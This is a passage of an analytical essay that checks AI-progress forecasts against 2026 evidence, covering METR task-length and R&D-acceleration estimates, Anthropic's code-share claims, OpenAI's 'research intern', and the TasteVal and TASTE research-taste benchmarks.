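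He also doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development before it could do all the engineering. Faster engineers still have to wait for experiments, which need scarce computing power. He estimated that making a company's engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster.

Greenblatt thought it might take one to four years to get from full automation of engineering to powerful AI. He expected a long tail of awkward skills that AI would be slow to learn.

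Greenblatt had some sympathy for people who ignored trends and just looked at what had happened. In the year and a half to late 2025, AI had gone from barely doing any software engineering by itself to being fairly good at it, and another 18 months like that might be enough. This argument is partly why he put the chance of a tenfold engineering speed-up by the end of 2026 as high as 15 percent.

### METR's task lengths, a year on

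Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, found that the best public models complete half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt's conversion to a company's own engineering tasks gives:

27 hours × 0.5 = 13.5 hours

That is a little under two working days. The timetable required "many months" by September. If that means only three months, or 480 working hours, AI would need to complete tasks about 36 times as long. Greenblatt's forecast of nearly a day was too low, but by less than a factor of two.

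The difference is easiest to see in how fast each path has task lengths doubling.

| Path | October 2025 | Later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 1.5 hours | 480 hours by September 2026 | 1.3 months |
| METR's result, halved | 1.5 hours | 13.5 hours by November 2026 | 4.1 months |
| Greenblatt's forecast | 1.5 hours | 8 hours by December 2026 | 5.8 months |

If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach three-month tasks around June 2028, 21 months later than in the timetable.

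The comparison with Greenblatt's forecast is less secure than the table makes it look, because METR changed the tasks. In January, METR (2026) revised its original set and found the same seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025. The harder problem was that few tasks were still difficult enough to test the models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low.

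The November result, 27 hours, is close to her original forecast, but it was measured partly on different tasks. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra was also 12 hours, although Astra is a far stronger model than Opus 4.6. Either the March estimate was too high or the newer tasks are harder for AI. If the tasks are harder, the numbers understate how far AI has beaten the trend that Greenblatt extrapolated.

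The timetable also describes the best system inside a company, while METR's 27 hours is for public models. If the best internal model is a full doubling ahead, it would complete tasks of about 27 hours after the conversion, which is still only three or four working days. The conversion was a guess, and Greenblatt later said the right factor might be two or three. Dividing METR's figure by three instead of two gives nine hours for public models.

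AI is further behind the timetable at high success rates. The timetable had AI completing 90 percent of tasks that take a few weeks, by September 2026. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt put the 80 percent time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour in April, and Huxiu gave 70 minutes for Astra. If the November models have the same ratio between the two horizons as Astra, 27 hours at 50 percent success corresponds to 2.6 hours at 80 percent. That is slightly below the three hours Greenblatt got from the trend. But he has since warned that this figure increasingly depends on unusual tasks that have little to do with ordinary software engineering.

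Newsroom America also describes two tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is particularly relevant to the timetable's February milestone, because AI that does all AI research must be able to design useful tests.

### The milestone that came early

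AI got ahead of the timetable on huge software projects whose results are easy to check, and Greenblatt changed his mind about them within months. The timetable had AI completing such projects from scratch around October or November 2026. His example was rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that by March 2026 AI already had a 50 percent chance of completing easily checked tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. By then, Claude had written a compiler for the language C almost entirely by itself.

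Greenblatt had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as METR's when the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. The actual multiple seemed to be around 20, and possibly more than 100.

An AI benefits in two ways when its work is easy to check. During training, the company can automatically reward good answers. Later, when the AI is working on a project, it can write tests and keep changing its code until they pass. A bad decision doesn't matter much if a failing test exposes it soon afterward.

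Greenblatt tried this himself on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of guidance from him, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. It then tried to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised, and made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It picked weak ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

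A company can easily check whether a faster version of an existing program gives the same answers as the old one. Most AI research is harder to check. Finding out whether a new training method works, for example, may require an expensive experiment and someone with the judgment to interpret it. Greenblatt therefore expected AI's new strength at easily checked work to speed up research moderately, until other work became the bottleneck.

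It still led him to nearly double his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to just under 30. He also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades. The Fermat project took 11 days instead of the expected years, which suggests he was right, although it was a project in mathematics, not software.

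### Did engineers become four times as productive?

Task lengths show what AI can do alone. The timetable's other measure, the engineering speed-up, also includes what people can do with AI's help, and estimates of it differ widely.

Greenblatt put the figure for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 at the beginning of April. He raised his guess to 1.75 after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model. He had expected AI to reach 1.75 at the end of December, so by his own estimate it got there about eight months early. His new guess was also very close to the 1.8 that the timetable gave for March.

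Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much higher number from the company's own employees. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. If that were an engineering speed-up, Anthropic would have been ahead of the timetable's figure for June.

Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having all its technical staff work 1.55 times as fast. He thought well-informed employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. He wrote that if he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median forecast for AI that can do all the coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years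 away.

The wording of the question matters because people change what they do once they have AI. Suppose an engineer used to spend all week on important code. With AI, she spends half the week on that code, working 1.5 times as fast, and the other half having AI build charts and dashboards that would take ten times as long by hand. Without AI, this week's work would take her 5.75 weeks. But she would never have built the charts and dashboards by hand, because they are worth only a fifth as much as important code that takes the same time to write. Her week's work is therefore worth 1.75 weeks of her old work. An honest answer to "how long would this have taken without AI?" would overstate her productivity more than threefold.

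Time saved on individual tasks has the same problem. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 coding sessions from January in which seven of its staff used Claude. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but they cover only tasks for which the staff had chosen to use Claude.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report that February. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

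Greenblatt thinks companies should keep using surveys, because they may be some of the best evidence available about an unreleased model. He would rather have answers from a few employees who understand exactly what the question means than from a random sample, and he would like an outside organisation to collect them. He also thinks companies should publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it.

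Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but creates others. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, and the company itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what it might mean. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

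research output = 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as much

But AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Kwa found that if it uses 1.83 times as many, the researchers' gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers might also be producing code that is fun to make but hardly useful. Kwa's central estimate of the gain across all of a researcher's work was about 2.5, not far below the timetable's "almost 3" for June. Engineers may have gained more.

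### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence since then comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

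That is a figure for the pace of AI progress, and the timetable uses the speed of engineers. Greenblatt has published a formula that helps to connect them. He attributes about a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, and two thirds to better methods. Better methods depend on both people and experiments, so if the staff work *L* times as fast with the same computing power:

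pace of AI progress = ⅓ + ⅔ × L^0.55

The table works backward from METR's estimates. The middle column raises the overall pace to the power of 0.8 to remove the fifth of the acceleration that METR didn't attribute to AI.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace due to AI | Implied speed-up of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 7.9 |

METR's range therefore includes speed-ups close to both Greenblatt's expectation and the timetable's requirement. At the low end, AI makes staff about 1.7 times as fast, close to what Greenblatt had expected for engineers at the end of 2026. The central estimate implies that AI makes staff 3.9 times as fast. Engineers probably gain more than their colleagues, so their speed-up could be close to the factor of 5 that the timetable required in September.

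The formula adds uncertainty because Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these the central estimate implies speed-ups of 12 and 2.9 respectively. All of these are well above his guess of 1.55 in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the AI-driven part of METR's estimate at 1.7 and moved their own forecasts earlier because of it.

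There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The main public measurement behind it is a combined benchmark score, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the improvement since. If 1.4 is the better figure, the same arithmetic gives a staff speed-up of only about 2.

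Outsiders also can't check the majority of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

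If METR is roughly right, AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do a two-week task alone. For example, an engineer who can give AI ten one-day tasks every morning and check them in the afternoon gets a lot done, even if she has to plan the project herself. The timetable assumed that task lengths and speed-ups would rise together. Greenblatt thought the timetable's speed-ups were too large for the abilities it described, but they may have been too small. This weakens one of his main reasons for doubting the forecast, that AI wouldn't speed up its own development much until it could do all the engineering.

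Nothing published by early December 2026 shows AI reaching the timetable's next milestone, doing all of a company's research engineering. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Even this optimistic reading is most of a year behind the timetable.

### What a hit or a miss would be worth

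Greenblatt assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's forecast meant a 50 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027. If it arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 6, or about 8 to 1 in favour of Anthropic's picture of AI. If it doesn't, the ratio is 94 ÷ 50, or a little under 2 to 1 in favour of Greenblatt's.

We may already have much of the evidence that a miss would provide. Suppose that in four fifths of the futures where powerful AI arrives by early 2027, and in no others, AI would by now be completing ordinary engineering tasks that take months. The 50 percent forecaster then gave a 60 percent chance to AI not doing so yet, which is what we see, and Greenblatt gave it 95 percent. This already favours Greenblatt by about 1.6 to 1. A miss in July would add only another 1.2 to 1, because the two ratios have to multiply to the same 1.9. On these assumptions, the 50 percent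 forecast should have fallen to about 17 percent by now, and Greenblatt's 6 percent to about 1 percent.

METR's estimate from inside Anthropic is evidence for the forecast of powerful AI in early 2027, because someone who held that forecast would have been less surprised by the estimate than Greenblatt was. If that person had thought such a finding 1.6 times as likely as Greenblatt did, it would cancel Greenblatt's lead, and his forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 suggests that the real ratio was higher. Greenblatt is probably right that powerful AI won't arrive by early 2027, but he may have been too slow to expect AI to speed up its own development.

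He had also said in advance how much strong progress would change his forecast. If AI had sped up engineering threefold and could complete multi-week tasks by June 2026, he would have raised his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15 percent and given it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the start of 2031.

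## Two forecasts whose dates have passed

In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. That October, OpenAI set a goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026. Both companies say they were right. Amodei was wrong on the most natural reading of his forecast, though he was closer than his critics thought in 2025. OpenAI probably met its goal, but only because it chose a modest definition of an intern.

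### Ninety percent of whose code?

Amodei said of a world where AI writes 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," so the deadline was September 2025. He was less definite about the next stage, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He said programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. He didn't say whose code he meant or whether throwaway scripts would count.

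By September 2025 Amodei was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei replied, "on many teams", though not uniformly. He also said teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. That month Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, told NPR that the tool wrote "most code" but wouldn't give a percentage, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

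Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He concluded that AI wrote about 90 percent of merged lines, meaning those added to a shared codebase, on a minority of teams and about half across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if every useful script counted, merged or not.

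The industry as a whole was much further behind. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast that autumn, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

Anthropic published a better figure in June 2026. "When AI builds itself" reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had been giving a figure of 90 percent or more because they were including scripts and experimental code.

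| Whose code | What counts | When | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | Code in production | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% |
| The whole industry | All code | Autumn 2025 | About 40% |
| Anthropic | Merged lines | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic | All useful code, including scripts | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% |
| Some Anthropic teams | Merged lines | October 2025 | About 90% |
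| Anthropic | Merged lines | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Anthropic | All code, including scripts | By June 2026 | 90% or more |

People usually measure how much code an engineer writes by something like merged lines. By that measure, the forecast failed in September 2025 even at Anthropic, where AI use was unusually heavy. It may have come true there by May 2026, because the 80 percent figure is conservative. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and ordinary software tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. For example, if Claude wrote 82 percent of all lines and those tools produced another 10 percent, Claude's share of the lines not produced by the tools would be 82 ÷ 90, or 91 percent.

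Missing the deadline by about eight months isn't a terrible result for a forecast that AI's share would rise from a few percent to 90 percent. Greenblatt read Amodei's words as a probability of about 65 percent by September 2025, which left a 35 percent chance of a miss. Even a critic who had been certain of a miss would gain a likelihood ratio over Amodei of only 100 ÷ 35, a little under 3 to 1. Greenblatt guessed that his own ratio was slightly more than 2 to 1.

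Greenblatt was more bothered by Amodei's words "absolutely true". Amodei had corrected himself a moment later, but not clearly enough to stop journalists from reporting the first version. Greenblatt worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit it if its forecast of powerful AI turned out wrong. He also didn't want to discourage forecasts, and said he would go out of his way to praise company leaders who made specific ones.

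Amodei's twelve-month forecast can't be proved false, because he said only that it "may" happen, but it had some support by the time the twelve months were up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Cherny said in January 2026 he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. The technology blog Daring Fireball revisited the forecast after the twelve months had passed, expecting to mock it, but concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new lines, though many of them were in programs nobody would otherwise have written.

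The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic fits that explanation. If the typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, she now merges 800. Claude's 80 percent share is 640 lines, which leaves 160, more than her entire daily output in 2024. Some of the 160 may be Claude's work that Anthropic failed to trace, but AI's share could have reached 80 percent without engineers writing less code themselves.

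### A 90 percent share and a 40 percent gain

In an invented example, an engineer used to merge 1,000 lines of product code a week, with a total value of 100. She now types half as much and has AI write the rest, along with some small internal tools she never had time for before. AI takes two lines to do what she would do in one. The tools are worth a twentieth as much per line as her own product code.

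| Merged in a week, with AI | Written by | Lines | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | The engineer | 500 | 50 |
| Product code | AI | 1,500 | 75 |
| Small internal tools | AI | 3,000 | 15 |
| Total | | 5,000 | 140 |

AI wrote 4,500 of the 5,000 lines, or 90 percent. She merged five times as many lines as before, and her work was worth 40 percent more. If the company left the small tools out of the count, AI's share would fall to 75 percent, but the value of her work would hardly change.

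A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so a 90 percent share should mean at least a fourfold gain. But code can be flawless, as the tools in the example might be, and still not matter much.

Time spent on other work limits the gain too. Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI does 90 percent of the coding for her. The same work now takes 22 hours, so she gets 1.8 times as much done. If she also has to spend six hours reading what the AI wrote, the gain falls to 1.4 times. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Kwa notes that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could increase code output only by a limited amount. Someone who splits her time evenly could at most double her output, so an eightfold increase suggests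 that many of the new lines needed less thought than the old ones or were worth less.

Amodei spoke of a tenfold gain in the autumn of 2025. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's staff were reporting at the time that Claude made them 20 to 40 percent faster. Both figures are self-reported, but the lower one fits better with AI writing half the merged code.

A 90 percent share can also go with a large gain. If each of AI's 4,500 lines had been as valuable as one of the engineer's own, she would have produced five times as much value. You can't work out the size of the gain from the share of lines alone.

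### OpenAI grades its intern

Sam Altman announced two goals for OpenAI in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). He called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. "Plausible" isn't a probability, and "intern-level" is vague, because some interns only fetch data while others write half a paper.

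On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The figure that got the most attention was the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organisation used for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The figure measures how long agents run, whether or not their work is useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly said that it shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

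Spending has the same weakness. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. That at least shows either that researchers find agents worth using or that nobody is limiting their spending.

OpenAI's evidence on whether the agents succeed is more useful and more mixed. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed somebody to step in at least once. Even if agents had succeeded at 80 percent of all tasks of that length, they would have finished fewer than 40 percent without help. OpenAI's post doesn't discuss success rates for tasks of a few days, the length in its definition.

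A more everyday piece of evidence is that researchers now ask each other less often for help fixing broken experiments, which is help one could reasonably expect from an intern. Several teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell.

Outsiders mostly objected that OpenAI had judged its own work. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had reached the goal "according to its own metrics".

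I think OpenAI probably did meet its definition, because the definition allows for so much human help. "Under human direction" doesn't limit how often a person can step in, and "can carry out" doesn't require success most of the time. To its credit, OpenAI published the intervention figures, which weaken the announcement, and said that people still set its research priorities and judge the results.

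A stricter check wouldn't be hard to run. An outside evaluator could take the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents and draw 100 at random from those that would take a skilled person two to four days. The intern would pass if it finished at least half of them correctly with no more than one correction per day of human work.

### Better milestones for 2028

OpenAI still has time to define its second goal more clearly. Harvey described the 2028 system as fully automated, but by September 2026 OpenAI was describing a researcher that works "under human supervision". The two descriptions are close if supervision means that a person approves the budget and reads the final report. But if a person has to correct the AI every few hours, the 2028 researcher could be little more than a better intern.

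The stricter reading is still far from met. METR's staff found in the autumn of 2026 that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to Globaia. That was at a different company, but probably one at a similar stage.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a milestone called the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is much more precise than the share of lines written by AI, because it compares what the company would lose in each case. The AI in the example above writes 90 percent of the engineer's code, but it clearly falls short of this milestone if it is useless without her.

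However, the milestone is weaker than it sounds, because a company could reach it while still needing its engineers. Suppose the engineers would produce 1 unit of software a month without AI, the AI would produce 2 without engineers, and together they produce 10. If the company had to give up one, it would give up the engineers, so it has an automated coder. But firing them would cut its output by four fifths. Companies are unlikely to face this choice in practice, so someone would have to estimate which they would give up, perhaps by giving the same project to engineers without AI and to AI working alone.

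In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project moved its forecasts earlier again in the autumn, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a more ambitious forecast in *Automating AI Research*, a May issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026). He gives a probability of 60 percent or more that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He means a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He calls this a reluctant view and says he formed it mainly from public information.

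Clark gave 30 percent for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means by the end of 2027, and no such system exists by then, his two numbers imply a 43 percent chance that one will arrive during 2028 (30 ÷ 70). He should therefore lower his forecast if 2027 ends without such a system, and people can check whether he does.

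He based the estimate on many test results that all showed the same trend. In late 2023 the best model fixed about 2 percent of the software problems in the SWE-Bench test, and by spring 2026 one fixed 93.9 percent. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. People were still ahead on the harder job of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. Human teams scored 51 percent, and the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 percent.

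The argument's main weakness is that these tests mostly measure engineering. Clark agreed that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubted that it needed to. In his view, AI mostly advances when people make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only every few years. He conceded that he couldn't name a more impressive flash of insight from an AI in the ten years since DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a famously inventive move in 2016. That objection is weaker now that, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge's account, Claude has supplied the decisive idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It keeps some force in other fields, because Clark also warned that maths and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI invention.

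The phrase "could plausibly" is a problem because it adds more doubt to a forecast that already has a probability. An AI that trained a small, slightly worse copy of itself would have built a successor of a sort. Clark expected a demonstration with a weaker model within a year or two, so he should say whether that would count. Greenblatt's version requires AI to advance the field at least as fast as human researchers would, and he gave it a little under 30 percent by the end of 2028. If the two men meant the same event, its arrival would favour Clark by about 2 to 1. They probably meant different events, and Clark's is easier to reach.

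### A test of experiments

Whether AI can do research without people depends partly on what researchers call taste, the judgement to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. Two tests from the second half of 2026 were meant to measure parts of it, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) created eight AI research problems from scratch and gave them to models in *TasteVal*. They keep those problems secret but published an example they didn't use, in which the model must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion. The pool covers nine languages, including German and Zulu, and is full of spam and cookie notices.

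The model being tested describes an experiment but never writes the code for it. A second AI, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment on a single chip and reports the results, and the model then plans its next experiment. This separates the model's ideas from its programming ability. The model can use 40 hours of chip time over at most five days.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to attempt the same problems with the same coding AI. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. So on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5, the top model, was compared with the best of about three people, not the best of 24. But its result is an average over six attempts at each problem, while the experts' result is their best attempt.

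The main score measures how efficiently each side used the chip:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

Runs rarely end with equal scores, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If an expert took all 40 hours to reach that score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The model refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed its score.

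The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are reaching the experts' results much sooner, but they aren't surpassing those results at nearly the same rate.

In the best human runs, people began by measuring how much a result varied when nothing had changed, and they later ignored any improvement smaller than that. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was luck.

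Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for much invention, or the problems may not have needed it.

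Kokotajlo's forecasts are sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of that rate into the AI Futures Project's model, using his settings from August, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that the kinds of taste they didn't measure improve just as fast.

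### A test of proposals

TasteVal leaves out, among other things, choosing which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to this by showing models two proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal experienced researchers preferred.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked 10 safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, about as often as by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, partly because some had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers on these pairs 77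 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5's score is only just distinguishable from chance. The human figure is also rough, and a more direct comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, puts it at 83 percent.

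Part of the gap arises because models judged proposals on how well they answered their questions, although the instructions to both models and human judges said to disregard this. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as its overall 60 percent, it got only about 23 percent of the other 18 pairs right. Random guessing would get half right, so 23 percent suggests that it was consistently using the wrong criterion. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

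### Why the two tests can disagree

TASTE and TasteVal both tested Claude Opus 5, so their disagreement doesn't come from testing different models. The model scored near chance on TASTE but about level with the experts on four of TasteVal's problems, with a multiplier of 1.12.

One difference is that TasteVal gives models feedback. A model can start with a poor idea, see a bad score and try something else, many times over, while in TASTE it has to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work. Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence that this matters. When they hid the scoring method on those four problems, so that models had to build their own measure of progress, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and AI. With only four problems, the drop could also be chance, but it is consistent with the TASTE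 results.

The tests also define success differently. TasteVal gives credit for whatever works, even if every expert would have advised against it, while TASTE gives credit for agreeing with experts. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose points on TASTE wherever it was right and they were wrong. The researchers agreed so little before they talked that they were surely wrong about some of the proposals, but we have no particular reason to think the models were right about those.

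A result from Anthropic falls between the two. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work where a person had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models to suggest the next step. An AI judge that could see how the work turned out preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 percent of the time. On another 127 moments, where the person had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So models can often spot a researcher's mistake, but their suggestions would also lead researchers away from many good decisions.

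To find out who judges proposals better, a funder could pay for both projects in each pair, then ask reviewers who hadn't seen the earlier scores which project they learned more from. Ten pairs wouldn't be enough, because a judge who is right 77 percent of the time would, on average, get fewer than two more pairs right than a judge who is right 60 percent of the time. All 92 pairs might be enough, but funding them would be expensive.

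Until someone tries, how much TASTE should worry Clark depends on whether he is right about how AI advances. If progress comes mostly from running experiments and fixing what breaks, TasteVal measures most of what his forecast requires. If progress depends on choosing the right project before there are any results, his forecast has a serious problem, because models barely do better than chance at that choice.

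## Contracts, forecasting questions and wagers that fix the rule in advance

From 2019 to 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of the companies' most valuable rights depend on whether AGI had arrived. Metaculus runs forecasting questions on when AGI will arrive, and Gary Marcus has a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage about AI's abilities. In each case, people had to write down in advance what would count. OpenAI and Microsoft kept changing their rule and then stopped relying on it. One of the Metaculus questions ended up depending on an Atari game from 1984, and the bet may depend on whether an AI's work deserves a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

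### What a declaration of AGI would have changed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. That July, OpenAI offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The public couldn't read the contract's definition of AGI until the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The definition repeats the one in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, including the phrase "most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

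OpenAI's board would decide when a system qualified as AGI. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded such a system. Microsoft would presumably have kept its rights to earlier models but lost access to the most important one. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy.

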